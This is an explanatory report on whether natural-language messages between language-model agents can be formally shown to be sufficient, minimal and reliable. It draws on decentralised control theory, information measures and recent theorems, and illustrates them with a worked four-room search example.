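# Can natural-language messages between AI agents be proved sufficient, minimal and reliable?

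## Language-model teams with partial views, and the question about their messages

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. At each step, the program gives the model text about the current situation and turns the model's continuation into an action, such as editing a file, moving a robot or sending a message to another agent. When several agents work on a task as a team, often none of them sees the whole situation, a condition researchers call partial observability. They make up for this by writing to one another, mostly in ordinary language.

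People who design teams of machines have long wanted guarantees about such messages. Decentralised control theory, which studies teams whose members act on different information, can sometimes provide them. In *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, a survey of how artificial agents communicate, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that open-ended language makes it much harder to reason formally about whether the messages of language-model agents are "sufficient, minimal, or reliable". Their argument depends on how these agents produce messages and on what the older theory assumes about messages.

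### From one agent's context to another agent's action

*From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical design. Two household agents prepare a meal, and each perceives only part of the kitchen. An observation module lists the objects within an agent's range, their locations and states, and what the partner is holding. The contents of a closed cabinet stay hidden until somebody opens it. A memory module keeps the common goal, the progress so far, and a log of messages and actions, which is cut to the most recent entries to limit its length. All of this goes into the prompt of a language model, which reasons about the situation and chooses an action. One possible action is to send a message, for instance to ask whether the partner has seen the cupcake. Sending it takes time that the agent could have spent searching, and the partner receives it as an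 observation one step later.

The model works one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the program draws one and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. Because the draw is random, two runs from the same context can produce different messages, such as "The cupcake is in the kitchen cabinet" and "Check the cabinet before you leave". Decoding settings such as the temperature control how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Once the model, the prompt and the decoding settings are fixed, each possible evidence x determines a probability distribution over messages, p(m | x), which is the agent's message rule.

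The agent that writes the message is the sender, and the one that acts on it is the receiver. The receiver never sees x. It gets the message as a few more lines in its own prompt, next to its own observations, and its model samples an action from the combination. Chen and colleagues put one round of this into symbols:

m_i ~ C_i(o_i, h_i), a_i ~ π_i(o_i, {m_j})

Agent i draws a message m_i from its communication policy C_i, which depends on its current observation o_i and a summary h_i of past messages and actions. It then draws an action a_i from its policy π_i, which depends on its observation and the messages m_j of the other agents.

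In software work, one agent often sees much more than the other. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, study a main agent that has inspected a code repository, earlier failures and the output of various tools, and an executor that has a much narrower view and must edit one file or choose one tool. The designer can send the executor nothing, a short message, or the main agent's entire context. If it gets the entire context, the executor has to work out which parts matter.

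Agents sometimes lack information they need even after pooling everything they know. In one task from *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026), agents design a menu from natural-language descriptions of a user's tastes that are scattered across the team. The descriptions can be incomplete or overlap, and two agents may hold different accounts of the same fact. Even an oracle that reads every description may fall short of the full reward, because some of the user's tastes are missing from all of them.

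Teams of language-model agents use ordinary language by default, mostly for practical reasons. People can read the messages, which helps with debugging and supervision. In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) reviewed the common frameworks for building agent teams, including AutoGen, CAMEL and CrewAI, and found that all of them rely on ordinary language. The designers of earlier agent languages such as KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) instead wrote down a meaning, preconditions and expected effects for every type of message.

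### The standard model of a team

The usual mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, defined it with problems in mind such as two robots pushing a box. It has these parts:

- a number of agents, 1 to n;
- a finite set S of states of the world;
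- for each agent i, a set A_i of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a_1, …, a_n), the chance that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take those actions;
- for each agent i, a finite set Ω_i of observations, and probabilities O(o_1, …, o_n | a_1, …, a_n, s′) for what the agents observe after the move;
- a single reward R(s, a_1, …, a_n), which the whole team shares;
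- a horizon T, the number of steps.

At each step, each agent receives only its own observation. A local policy maps an agent's history of observations to its next action, and a joint policy consists of one local policy per agent. The team's goal is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) still uses essentially the same setup, with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards.

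*A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) describes a standard test problem in which two agents stand in a hallway with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. An agent that listens hears the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time. The team's reward is 20 if both agents open the treasure door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, and −100 if they open different doors. Suppose each agent listens once and then opens the door away from the sound. Both hear correctly with probability 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, but with probability 0.255 they hear different things and open different doors. The expected reward of that move is about −12. Suppose instead that each agent first tells the other, in one word, where it heard the tiger, and they open a door only if they agree. If they disagree, they listen again, for a reward of −2. The expected reward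 of the same move rises to about +13, even though the agents hear no more accurately than before.

*Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) adds communication to the Dec-POMDP through an alphabet Σ of possible messages and a penalty for each message, which is zero for silence. Each agent now has two policies. One maps its observations and the messages it has received to an action, and the other maps the same history to a message. In each cycle, an agent acts, observes, and then may send a message.

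Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, likewise keep messages apart from actions that change the world. In their version a message changes only what the other agents believe, and every agent updates its beliefs twice per step, once after its own observation and once after the messages come in. They also make two assumptions that matter a good deal for language models. All agents hold the same model of the problem and know that they all hold it, and every message arrives at once and without error. (These three papers first appeared in 2000, 2008 and 2002; the later years are those of the online copies.)

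Oliehoek and Amato stress that the ingredients do not include what a message means. Sending the symbol A only causes an observation in the other agents, who can then make their actions depend on it. If A ends up meaning "I heard the tiger on the left", it does so because the best joint policy uses it that way. Solving for the joint policy therefore also settles what the messages mean, according to what earns the team the most reward. Oliehoek and Amato also mention a second case, in which messages have a specified meaning from the start and the agents need some mechanism for turning that meaning into beliefs.

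The definition allows messages to be sentences. Seo and colleagues model their kitchen agents this way, as a Dec-POMDP with both physical actions and communication actions. The alphabet then becomes very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 20 tokens per message, Σ has 10^100 members. The words also have meanings that do not come from the team's reward. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) describes the gap between theory and practice as one between the symbolic states and actions of formal models and the free-form utterances of actual agents. According to its review of earlier work, nobody had explicitly measured whether dialogue brings the agents' world models into agreement or only lets them divide up tasks.

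### A four-room example and four measures of information

From here on, this report uses an invented example simple enough to work out by hand. An observer sees which of four rooms in a building holds a casualty, with each room equally likely. The observer also sees the colour of the walls, which is one of eight equally likely colours and is independent of the casualty's location. A second agent waits at the entrance. It has seen neither the casualty nor the walls, and it must choose one room to enter. The observer may send it a message before it chooses.

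X is the sender's evidence (room and colour together), M is the message, and Y is the target, the quantity the receiver must get right. Here Y is the room with the casualty. Without a message, the receiver picks the right room one time in four.

**Entropy** measures how uncertain a quantity is. For a target with probabilities p(y) it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

and its unit is the bit. Four equally likely rooms give 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the casualty. The wall colour has 3 bits, so the observer's evidence has 5 bits in all, of which 2 matter. Lopsided odds lower the figure: if one room had probability 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the entropy would be about 1.36 bits.

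**Mutual information** is the amount by which one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another, on average:

I(Y;M) = H(Y) − H(Y|M)

where H(Y|M) is the average entropy of Y that remains after the message. Say that rooms 1 and 2 lie on the west side of the building, rooms 3 and 4 on the east, and the observer reports only the side. Two equally likely rooms remain, so H(Y|M) is 1 bit and the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. A report of the wall colour alone would have a mutual information of 0 with the target.

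**Conditional mutual information**, I(A;B|C), is how much information A gives about B once C is known. The most useful case for messages is I(Y;X|M), the information that the sender's evidence X would still give the receiver about the target Y after the message M. If the observer reports only the side of the building, this is 1 bit. If the observer names the room, it is 0, whether or not the message also gives the colour of the walls. The same measure can account for what the receiver already knows. If the receiver can see from its own view V which side the casualty is on, a report of the side gives it I(Y;M|V) = 0 bits, although the same report would give 1 bit to a receiver without that view.

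**Log loss** scores a forecast. If the receiver gives probability q to the room that holds the casualty, its log loss is −log₂ q. A receiver that spreads its belief evenly over four rooms loses 2 bits. One that puts 0.9 on the right room loses about 0.15 bits, and one that puts only 0.01 on it loses about 6.6, so log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Log loss also ties the other measures to performance. An ideal receiver, which knows the message rule and updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, has an average log loss of exactly H(Y|M), the lowest any receiver can achieve. Each bit of mutual information between the message and the room lowers this minimum by one bit.

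All of these figures, except the log loss of a single forecast, are averages over a message rule and the situations in which the agent uses it, so a single sentence doesn't have them on its own. "The casualty is in room 3" carries 2 bits if the observer always names the correct room, but no information if the observer writes "room 3" whatever it sees. Proving something about messages therefore requires knowing, bounding or estimating how the sender chooses its words, which for a language model depends on pretraining, prompts and random draws.

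### The argument in the survey

Chen and colleagues come to the question near the end of a long survey that covers three research traditions: agents that learn signals by reinforcement learning, agents that evolve small languages of their own, and agents that run on language models. Section 7.6.4 looks at the third group from the standpoint of decentralised control. In the classical theory, they write, a message is a signal with a well-defined meaning, and its value lies in what it adds to estimating the state, to coordination and to long-run objectives. Eloquence counts for nothing. Designers choose signals and policies together, which is why an analyst can ask how much a signal leaves out, how much of it is redundant, and how much performance the team loses. Against that background their case against free text has three premises and a conclusion:

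1. The meanings of a language model's messages come from pretraining on large bodies of text. Nobody has optimised them for the team's control objective.
2. Random decoding and sensitivity to the wording of prompts introduce "unbounded variability" into the messages.
3. Decentralised decisions over a long horizon require stability, and variability of this kind is incompatible with it.
4. Therefore the field needs new theoretical tools that can reconcile open-ended language with the principles of control under limited communication.

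The remark about sufficient, minimal and reliable messages follows from the first premise. If the reward did not shape the meanings, an analyst cannot tell what a message conveys from the solution of the control problem. The second and third premises are mainly relevant to reliability. Chen and colleagues call reasoning about these properties difficult, but they do not call it impossible.

Earlier in the survey, they argue that variability matters because a language model may produce different messages in the same state, which makes their influence on other agents inconsistent. It also makes learning harder, because it is difficult to tell whether a message contributed to an episode's good or bad outcome. Methods from reinforcement learning have formal guarantees, including bounds on the return gap, which is the expected reward that a team loses compared with one in which every agent sees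 everything. According to the survey, communication between language models currently lacks comparable guarantees of convergence, optimality or robustness.

As evidence, they cite empirical studies of language-model teams that report inconsistent messages over time, fragile coordination and breakdowns in robustness. They match these failures against five requirements that decentralised control places on communication: grounded meanings, predictable signals, economy, a link to the control objective, and robustness when the other agents change their behaviour. Separately from this argument, they suggest a design that divides the work between language models and learned signals.

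Zhou and colleagues argue for something close to the first premise in a different way. Language models learn to predict the next token in a text, and that objective does not reward an agent for keeping to its role or tracking what its teammates depend on. They also point out that a model's internal state is a long list of continuous numbers, while a message is a short string of discrete symbols, and many different states may lead to the same string. When that happens, the receiver cannot recover the sender's state from the words. How much that loss matters depends on the target. In the four-room case, a receiver that reads "room 3" has all the information it needs, even though the message leaves out nearly everything about the observer's internal state.

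### Three properties and why they come apart

Chen and colleagues do not formally define "sufficient", "minimal" and "reliable" in that passage, but the terms can be defined using standard ideas. A message is sufficient if an ideal receiver who has it would learn nothing more about the target from the sender's remaining evidence. A message is minimal if it is sufficient and keeps only the distinctions that the target requires. A message channel is reliable if, over repeated runs and steps, its messages lead to the right decision with a stated probability, or to decisions with a stated expected loss.

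Proving one of these properties does not prove the others. In the four-room case, "Room 3, green walls" is sufficient, but a sender that always reports both facts transmits 5 bits where 2 would do, so its messages are not minimal. "East side" is shorter still, but it is not minimal either, because it is not sufficient. Brevity is easy to confuse with minimality, particularly in text, where a wordy message may distinguish no more cases than a short one.

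A message can also be insufficient even when it gives the best advice available to the sender, because that advice may leave out the information the receiver needs. In an example from *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), Alice sees the first of two bits and Bob sees the second. Action A is correct unless both bits are 0, and the chance of two zeros is slightly under a quarter, say 0.22, with 0.26 for each other combination. Alice may tell Bob only which action she thinks is best. A is certain to be right if her bit is 1 and about 54% likely to be right if it is 0, so she recommends A either way. Bob therefore learns nothing about her bit, and the pair is right 78% of the time. If she instead sends the probability that A is right (100% or 54%), Bob can work out her bit, and the pair is always right.

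Neither reliability nor sufficiency implies the other. If an observer names the correct room 99 times in 100 and otherwise names one of the other three at random, its messages are not strictly sufficient, because its evidence would still give the receiver about 0.1 bits more on average. A rescue team might be content with them anyway, at least for a single decision. Another observer might never err but call the four rooms rose, tulip, lily and iris. For an ideal receiver, which by definition knows the message rule, these messages are sufficient and minimal. A receiver that has never learned the code will find the casualty one time in four, no better than with no message at all. Real receivers are more like this second kind than the theory assumes. Xie and colleagues call them bounded, meaning that they have limited computation and a fixed way of reading, and prove that such a receiver can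 fail with a message that contains everything it needs.

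## What decentralised control can prove about messages

A guarantee in decentralised control is a theorem about a team problem whose states, observations, reward and permitted messages are fully specified. The theorem identifies the best joint policy or bounds how far another policy can fall short of it. The oldest of these results concern teams whose members do not communicate.

### When actions double as signals

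Roy Radner's *Team Decision Problems* (1962) deals with teams whose members each observe something, act once and share a single cost function. No member's action affects what another observes. Radner proved that if the cost is quadratic and the uncertain quantities are jointly Gaussian, the best rule for every member is linear, meaning that the member's action is a weighted sum of its observations plus a constant. An engineer can therefore solve for the weights without having to consider nonlinear rules.

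In Radner's problem, if no single member can improve the team's result by changing its own rule, then the rules are the best possible for the whole team. This is no longer true when members can send messages. Suppose the observer in the four-room case writes "room 1" whatever it sees, and the receiver always enters room 1. Neither can improve the result alone, because the receiver ignores the message and the message carries no information. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) describes a standard procedure that improves one member's rule at a time until no member can improve the result alone. In the four-room case, the procedure can stop at these rules, with the team finding the casualty one time in four.

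Hans Witsenhausen's *A counterexample in stochastic optimum control* (1968) keeps the quadratic cost and the Gaussian noise but lets one controller affect what the other sees. An upstream controller sees a number x₀, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and adds u₁ to it. A downstream controller sees the result, x₁ = x₀ + u₁, blurred by Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and chooses u₂. The team pays

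k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²

so it pays once for the upstream push and again for the downstream controller's error in guessing x₁.

When k = 0.2 and σ = 5, the best pair of linear rules has an average cost of about 0.96. The average cost falls to about 0.40 if the upstream controller instead moves every positive x₀ to +5 and every negative one to −5. The state then in effect carries a one-bit message, because the downstream controller can almost always distinguish +5 from −5 through noise of size 1. A linear rule can stretch or shrink x₀, but it leaves a continuous range of values, which the noise blurs.

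Control theorists call this temptation a "signaling-incentive". *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) explains that a controller chooses its action partly for its direct effect and partly for what a teammate can learn from it. The information structure alone does not cause the trouble. According to *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016), linear rules are optimal in a variant where each agent has the same information as in the original but the team has a different objective. The best rules for Witsenhausen's own version were still unknown in 2016. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, confirmed numerically that linear rules do better than nonlinear ones for some parameters and worse for others. The boundary between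 these cases was still a subject of research in October 2026, when *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026) appeared.

Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, argue that the core of the difficulty remains even when the controllers have a separate channel between them. They also found two variants of the counterexample, one with bounded noise and one with an adversarial disturbance, in which rules that round the state to fixed levels beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. A proof about a team's messages therefore has to take the team's actions into account. A coding agent that edits a file tells whoever opens the file next something about what it found, whether or not it also writes a message.

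### How hard it is to find the best messages

With a Dec-POMDP, the designer can in principle list every joint policy and pick the best, but the list grows very fast with the number of steps. In the tiger problem, with three actions and two possible sounds per agent, the team has 729 deterministic joint policies over two steps, about 4.8 million over three, and about 2 × 10^14 over four.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that deciding whether a team can reach a given total reward within a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It follows that no algorithm solves all finite Dec-POMDPs in polynomial time, and unlike most results of this kind, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

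Communication makes the problem easier if it is immediate, doesn't reduce the team's reward, and lets messages carry whole observations. Pynadath and Tambe proved that, under these conditions, a team loses nothing by sharing everything at every step. All agents then hold the same information, so the team becomes a single decision-maker. Goldman and Zilberstein make the same reduction. If the pooled observations reveal the state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Otherwise it becomes an ordinary POMDP, the single-agent version of the model, which is still PSPACE-hard (no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and most experts expect that none exists). If sending messages reduces the team's reward, the team must also decide which ones are worth sending, and in general the problem is NEXP-complete again.

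Sending everything is trivially sufficient. For language models, this means pasting one agent's entire context into another's prompt. The theorem applies to this case only if the second agent makes perfect use of what it reads.

### Planning from what everybody knows

Most real teams share some of their information. Nayyar and colleagues found a way to solve such problems exactly, which researchers call the common-information method. In their model every agent has a private memory, and all agents can read a shared memory. After each action, each agent copies part of its private data into the shared memory, following a protocol that the designer fixed in advance. The method has five stages:

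1. Imagine a coordinator who can read the shared memory and nothing else. At each step it hands every agent a prescription, a table that gives an action for each possible state of that agent's private data.
2. Treat the coordinator as a single decision-maker. It faces a POMDP in which the hidden state consists of the world plus everybody's private data, and the available "actions" are prescriptions.
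3. Solve this POMDP with standard techniques. The coordinator needs only its current belief Π, the probability of each hidden state given the shared memory, and it can work backwards from the last step.
4. Prove that nothing has changed in value. Every joint policy of the real team corresponds to a strategy of the coordinator with the same expected cost, and the reverse also holds.
5. Dismiss the coordinator. All agents read the same shared memory, so each can compute Π and its own prescription, and look up its action.

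If two agents see a common bit, each also sees a private bit, and each must choose between two actions, then each agent can see four combinations of bits. Each therefore has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of rules. The coordinator handles the two values of the common bit separately and compares 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, so it needs 32 evaluations instead of 256.

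The resulting theorem shows that Π is sufficient, meaning there is an optimal joint policy in which each agent acts only on its private data and Π. An agent can therefore replace its log of past messages with this probability distribution without making the team perform worse. But to compute Π, each agent must know how the world changes, how likely each observation is, and which rules its teammates have been following, because a teammate's past actions mean different things under different rules. The model also assumes that all sets are finite and that messages are raw data, so no agent has to interpret a paraphrase.

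### Which kinds of sharing stay tractable

Nayyar and colleagues take the sharing protocol as given. In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) let the agents choose what to share as well as how to act, with a penalty for each item shared. They ask when a computer can still find a near-optimal strategy for the team. The answer depends on the information structure, meaning who knows what and when.

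In the favourable case, called quasi-classical, any agent influenced by another's action also knows everything the other agent knew when it acted. It can then work out the reasons for the action, so nobody gains by signalling through actions. The same property makes linear rules optimal again for problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Witsenhausen's example lacks this property because the downstream controller never learns x₀. A team in which everybody learns everybody else's observations and actions one step late has it. Liu and colleagues proved that, without the property, finding a near-optimal strategy is PSPACE-hard, even if the agents' pooled observations are informative about the state.

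A quasi-classical start is not enough, though. If each agent may use its private information to decide what to share, the decision itself becomes a signal. In the four-room case, for example, the observer could agree with the receiver that silence means room 1. Liu and colleagues proved that finding the best strategy is NP-hard when agents can decide this way, so they require agents to decide what to share using only information that everybody already has. An agent may follow the rule "send your latest reading if the team has heard nothing for three steps", even if the reading is private, but it may not choose to send a reading because the reading is surprising.

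With this restriction and several technical ones, they obtain algorithms that run in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. One version plans with a known model and another learns from samples. They list eight patterns of sharing that qualify, most of them only under further conditions on the reward or the dynamics.

An agent that writes in free text constantly breaks the central restriction. For example, the household agent of Seo and colleagues mentions the cupcake because it has just seen the cupcake. This behaviour is sensible, but it puts the problem in the class that Liu and colleagues proved hard. Their result rules out an efficient method for finding the best strategy in every such problem, but not good strategies or a proof that a particular strategy is good.

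Their own experiments show how far a trained team can fall short of the theory. They ran the algorithms on the tiger problem and on a task in a three-by-three grid, with 20 random seeds and one-step-delayed sharing as the baseline. Over ten steps of the tiger problem, the average total reward rose from 3.31 with no further sharing to 3.69 when further sharing carried a small penalty (already subtracted) and 3.87 with full sharing. In the grid, it rose from 0.73 to 1.03 with the small penalty but fell to 0.15 with full sharing. More information can't make an optimal team do worse, since the team could always ignore it. The fall must therefore come from the algorithm's approximations or its learning.

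### A bound on what short labels cost

The results so far identify an optimum or describe how hard it is to find. Chen, Lan and Joe-Wong (2023), in *RGMComm*, instead bound the loss from a given set of messages. (Two of the three also wrote the survey that questions guarantees for language.) In their setting, agent j sends only a label, m_j = g(o_j), for its current observation. The return gap then satisfies

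J(π*) − J(π, g) ≤ O(√ε · n · Q_max)

Here J(π*) is the long-run average reward of the best fully informed team, and J(π, g) is that of the best team that has to rely on the labels. The three quantities on the right have the following meanings:

- **ε** measures how badly the labels lump observations together. For each observation, list the long-run value of every action, in every situation the other agents might be in. Observations with the same label form a cluster. ε is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between an observation's list and the average list of its cluster.
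- **n** is the number of agents. The proof replaces one agent's observations with labels at a time and adds up n losses.
- **Q_max** is the length of the longest such list of values. It converts an angle into an amount of reward.

The O notation omits a constant factor. The square root comes from the angle between an observation's list and its cluster's average. A policy given only the label must choose the same action for the whole cluster, so it does best by choosing for the average. The part of an observation's list that points in the same direction as the average causes no loss. The rest is perpendicular to the average, and its length is at most Q_max times the sine of the angle. For small angles, the sine is proportional to √ε.

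In the four-room case, suppose the team scores 1 for choosing the right room and 0 otherwise. The label "room 3" covers eight observations, one for each wall colour, and all eight have identical action values. So ε is 0 and the bound on the loss is 0, although the label discards 3 of the observer's 5 bits. If the only labels are "west" and "east", every observation's list of action values is at 45 degrees to its cluster's average. This makes ε about 0.29 and √ε about 0.54. The actual loss is 0.5, because the team chooses the right room half the time.

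Chen, Lan and Joe-Wong work through a case in which one agent has four possible observations and a single bit to describe them. They pair the observations whose action-value vectors point in nearly the same direction, with cosine distances of 0.03 and 0.02. The average reward drops from 39.1375 with full information to 38.775, a loss of less than 1%.

The bound holds for any finite set of labels and any function g, even one that wasn't optimised for the task. It would therefore cover labels that came out of pretraining, provided that the same observation always produced the same label and the receivers played the best policy for those labels. Computing ε is hard because it depends on the action values of a fully informed team. In the experiments, a neural network estimates these values during training, but imperfectly. In a pursuit task, teams with more than four labels earned more reward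 than the team with full observability. No team can beat a fully informed optimum, so the comparison team was not optimal, and the measured gap isn't quite the gap in the theorem.

### What an optimal message depends on

In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) ask what the best message contains when the sender has only R bits per decision. They prove three theorems about the optimum that don't depend on any learning method, then train agents and measure how close the agents come to it.

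Theorem 1 concerns content. An action's advantage is the amount by which it beats the policy's usual choice in the same situation. Chauhan and Bera define a statistic Ψ of the sender's history H, which combines two things: what H implies about the receiver's own information, and how much each possible response by the receiver would be worth. At every step where the bit limit is actually costly, an optimal message M satisfies

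I(H; M | Ψ, U) = 0

where U is randomness that the agents share in advance. Once Ψ is known, the message reveals nothing further about what the sender has seen. Sending without loss takes as many bits as the entropy of Ψ, which may be far below the entropy of the state.

To prove this, suppose an optimal message revealed something beyond Ψ. The sender could instead send a message drawn at random from those it would produce given Ψ alone. The receiver would do just as well, because Ψ contains everything that matters to its choice. But the new message would use less information, and information is penalised at this step, so the original message could not have been optimal.

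Theorem 1 is more about minimality than sufficiency. It describes what an optimal message leaves out, and with too few bits even an optimal message is insufficient. The trade-off resembles the information bottleneck, a general method for compressing evidence while keeping what it reveals about a target. In the four-room case, under the theorem, the observer should leave out the walls. Chauhan and Bera also measured the loss from ignoring the theorem in a small family of problems that they solved exactly. Messages designed to reconstruct the sender's observation as accurately as possible scored 0.9064, where the optimum was 1. Optimal communication added 0.20 in total, so these messages lost 47% of the possible gain. That percentage applies only to this family, since the theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

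Theorem 2 concerns time. A compressed message leaves the team with slightly wrong beliefs, and the question is whether the errors pile up. Let e_t be the error in the team's shared belief at step t, and ε_t the new error that the message at step t introduces (this ε is an error in beliefs and has nothing to do with the cosine distance in RGMComm). Chauhan and Bera show that

e_t ≤ ρ · e_{t−1} + ε_t

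The number ρ depends on the environment. It is small if the environment's randomness and the agents' new observations quickly shrink old errors, a property called filter stability. With ρ = 0.5 and a new error of 0.01 at each step, the total error never exceeds 0.02. With ρ = 1, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible error, after 100 steps.

The lost reward then grows in proportion to εH over a horizon of H steps if beliefs are stable (ρ below 1), and to εH² in the worst case. The linear rate also requires either that the team discounts future rewards or that a single mistake can lose only a limited amount of reward, however many steps remain. The short statement of the theorem leaves out this condition, but without it the proof gives H² even for stable beliefs. On small exact problems, the loss grew as H to the power 1.08 in the stable cases and 2.01 in a family where a team that loses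 track never recovers. In another family, the exponent stayed near 1.08 even with ρ above 1, so a high ρ allows faster growth but does not guarantee it.

Theorem 3 concerns whether separately designed teams could understand each other. It shows that all optimal codes are the same except for the names of the symbols, which may differ from one publicly known situation to another, if three conditions hold. The bit limit must be tight enough to matter, the tasks must be varied enough that every distinction is useful, and no two ways of grouping the evidence may be equally good. The last condition is easy to violate. If the observer in the four-room case has only three words, two rooms must share a word, and any two will do. If one team merges rooms 1 and 2 and another merges rooms 3 and 4, no renaming turns one code into the other. Chauhan and Bera found the same thing by enumerating a small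 problem, where the optimal codes agreed up to renaming with two or four symbols but not with three.

### Two bits by design and two bits by learning

Chauhan and Bera built three simulated robot tasks for their experiments. In each task, one agent sees which of four values a hidden variable has, and the other must act on it. The sender gets exactly 2 bits per decision, which gives it four symbols, enough to name the value. An engineered sender names the value using a fixed script, while its partner learns to respond. A learned sender has the same four symbols but must discover how to use them through reinforcement learning.

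The informative task involves two robot arms that carry a bar to a target. One arm cannot see the target, and the experimenters also blanked out its view of the bar, since the bar's movement would give away where the partner was steering. Over 25 random seeds, the average success rates were:

| Sender | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No message | 0.494 |
| Learned, 2 bits | 0.562 |
| Engineered, 2 bits | 0.936 |
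| Unrestricted channel | 0.984 |

Chance could easily explain the difference between the learned sender and silence (p = 0.40). The engineered sender beats the learned one by 0.374, which is well beyond chance. Both have the same four symbols, so the channel's capacity can't explain the gap. The runs fall into two groups that the averages hide, one that mostly solves the task and one that mostly fails. The learned channel moves only a few runs from the second group to the first.

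The learned sender's success rate rose to 0.857 when it started with a partner already trained with the engineered code. These runs also inherited trained movements and had twice the total training time, which explains part of the improvement. Still, the result shows that the channel can carry a good code and that training does not destroy it. Learning fails to find such a code, much as it does for the observer who always writes "room 1" to a partner who never listens. Two other learning methods for the channel reached 0.691 and 0.486. All runs used the same family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, so a different kind of learner might do better.

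How useful a message is also depends on the physical set-up. When two simulated humanoids carried a box by fixed handles, every team succeeded almost every time, even those that exchanged no messages, because each humanoid could feel where the other was going. This is another form of Witsenhausen's point, with the box serving as the communication channel.

In the third task, a drone sees which of four sectors holds a goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The agents have no physical contact, and here the learned codes work, with an average success rate of 0.980 within a team. When Chauhan and Bera paired each drone with every other team's vehicle, a total of 600 combinations, success fell to 0.144. A scripted vehicle that picks a sector and drives there without any message does better, at 0.242. The best renaming of symbols they found recovered only about 17% of the lost success,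 and a deliberately scrambled renaming recovered about 9%.

Theorem 3 is about optimal codes, and trained codes are not guaranteed to be optimal, so this result does not contradict it. The task is also not a fair test of the theorem, because episodes end as soon as the vehicle arrives, which leaves almost no data from the later situations in which the renaming might differ. Chauhan and Bera therefore treat the experiment as uninformative about the theorem.

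The survey's first premise counts it against language models that their words get their meaning from pretraining rather than from the team's reward. The cross-play result bears on this premise because, when reward alone shaped the meanings, each team ended up with a private code, if it found a useful one at all. Two language models start with a largely shared vocabulary, so they may not have to search for a code or end up with mismatched ones. However, Chauhan and Bera did not test language models, and a shared vocabulary doesn't show that a particular message contains what the receiver needs.

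### What the theorems assume, and what free text breaks

| Assumption | Where it matters | With free text |
|---|---|---|
| The set of messages is finite | Nearly everywhere | Holds, because messages have a maximum length, but the set is far too large to search |
| The designer knows the transition and observation probabilities and the reward | Exact planning, common information | Usually fails, because of the task more than the language: nobody has such a model of a code repository |
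| The designer chooses message rules and action policies together | Every claim that a joint policy is optimal | Fails: pretraining settles most of what the words mean |
| Every agent knows the others' rules | Common information, Theorems 1 to 3 | Fails: an agent can't compute how likely another model was to write a given sentence |
| Only common information determines what an agent shares | The efficient algorithms of Liu and colleagues | Fails: agents report what strikes them in their own observations |
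| Messages reach everybody within the step | Theorems 1 to 3 | Depends on the software, not on the wording |

Theorem 1 allows a sender to choose its message at random, so randomness is not on the list of failures. However, the proofs require the receiver to know the probabilities. RGMComm's bound is stricter because it assumes a single fixed label for each observation.

When messages break an assumption of a proof, the proof no longer applies, but the messages may still be good. Most communication that agents learn by reinforcement learning, the survey's standard of comparison, also lacks a proof. Chen and colleagues name CommNet, in which agents pool vectors of numbers, and TarMAC, in which agents use attention to select relevant messages, as examples that match the requirements of decentralised control. Training shapes these signals for the team's reward, so they meet the condition of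 joint choice that free text fails. But in their chapter on future research, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that results on optimality, convergence and performance bounds for learned communication "remain scarce", and they list upper bounds on the return gap as future work. Unlike CommNet and TarMAC, RGMComm has such a bound, because its designers built the messages around a quantity they could bound.

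## Sufficiency: does the message carry what the decision needs?

Even when pretraining has settled what a team's words mean, an analyst can still ask how much of the evidence gets through to the decision. Let U be the private evidence of all the agents together, S the information they all share, M everything that reaches the agent who decides, and Y the target. (If the deciding agent has observations of its own, they count as part of M.) The messages are sufficient if, for every combination that can occur,

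p(y | s, m, u) = p(y | s, m)

That is, seeing the raw evidence as well would not change an ideal receiver's forecast. Equivalently,

I(Y;U|S,M) = 0

The test for sufficiency is the same however the words got their meaning, whether the message is in a code that a team learned from reward or in plain English. The survey's first premise therefore does not by itself rule out sufficiency. The test depends on the target and on the probabilities that connect the target to the evidence.

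### The state, a forecast and an action

In the four-room case, the message "room 3" is sufficient for locating the casualty but not for reconstructing everything the observer saw, because it omits the wall colour.

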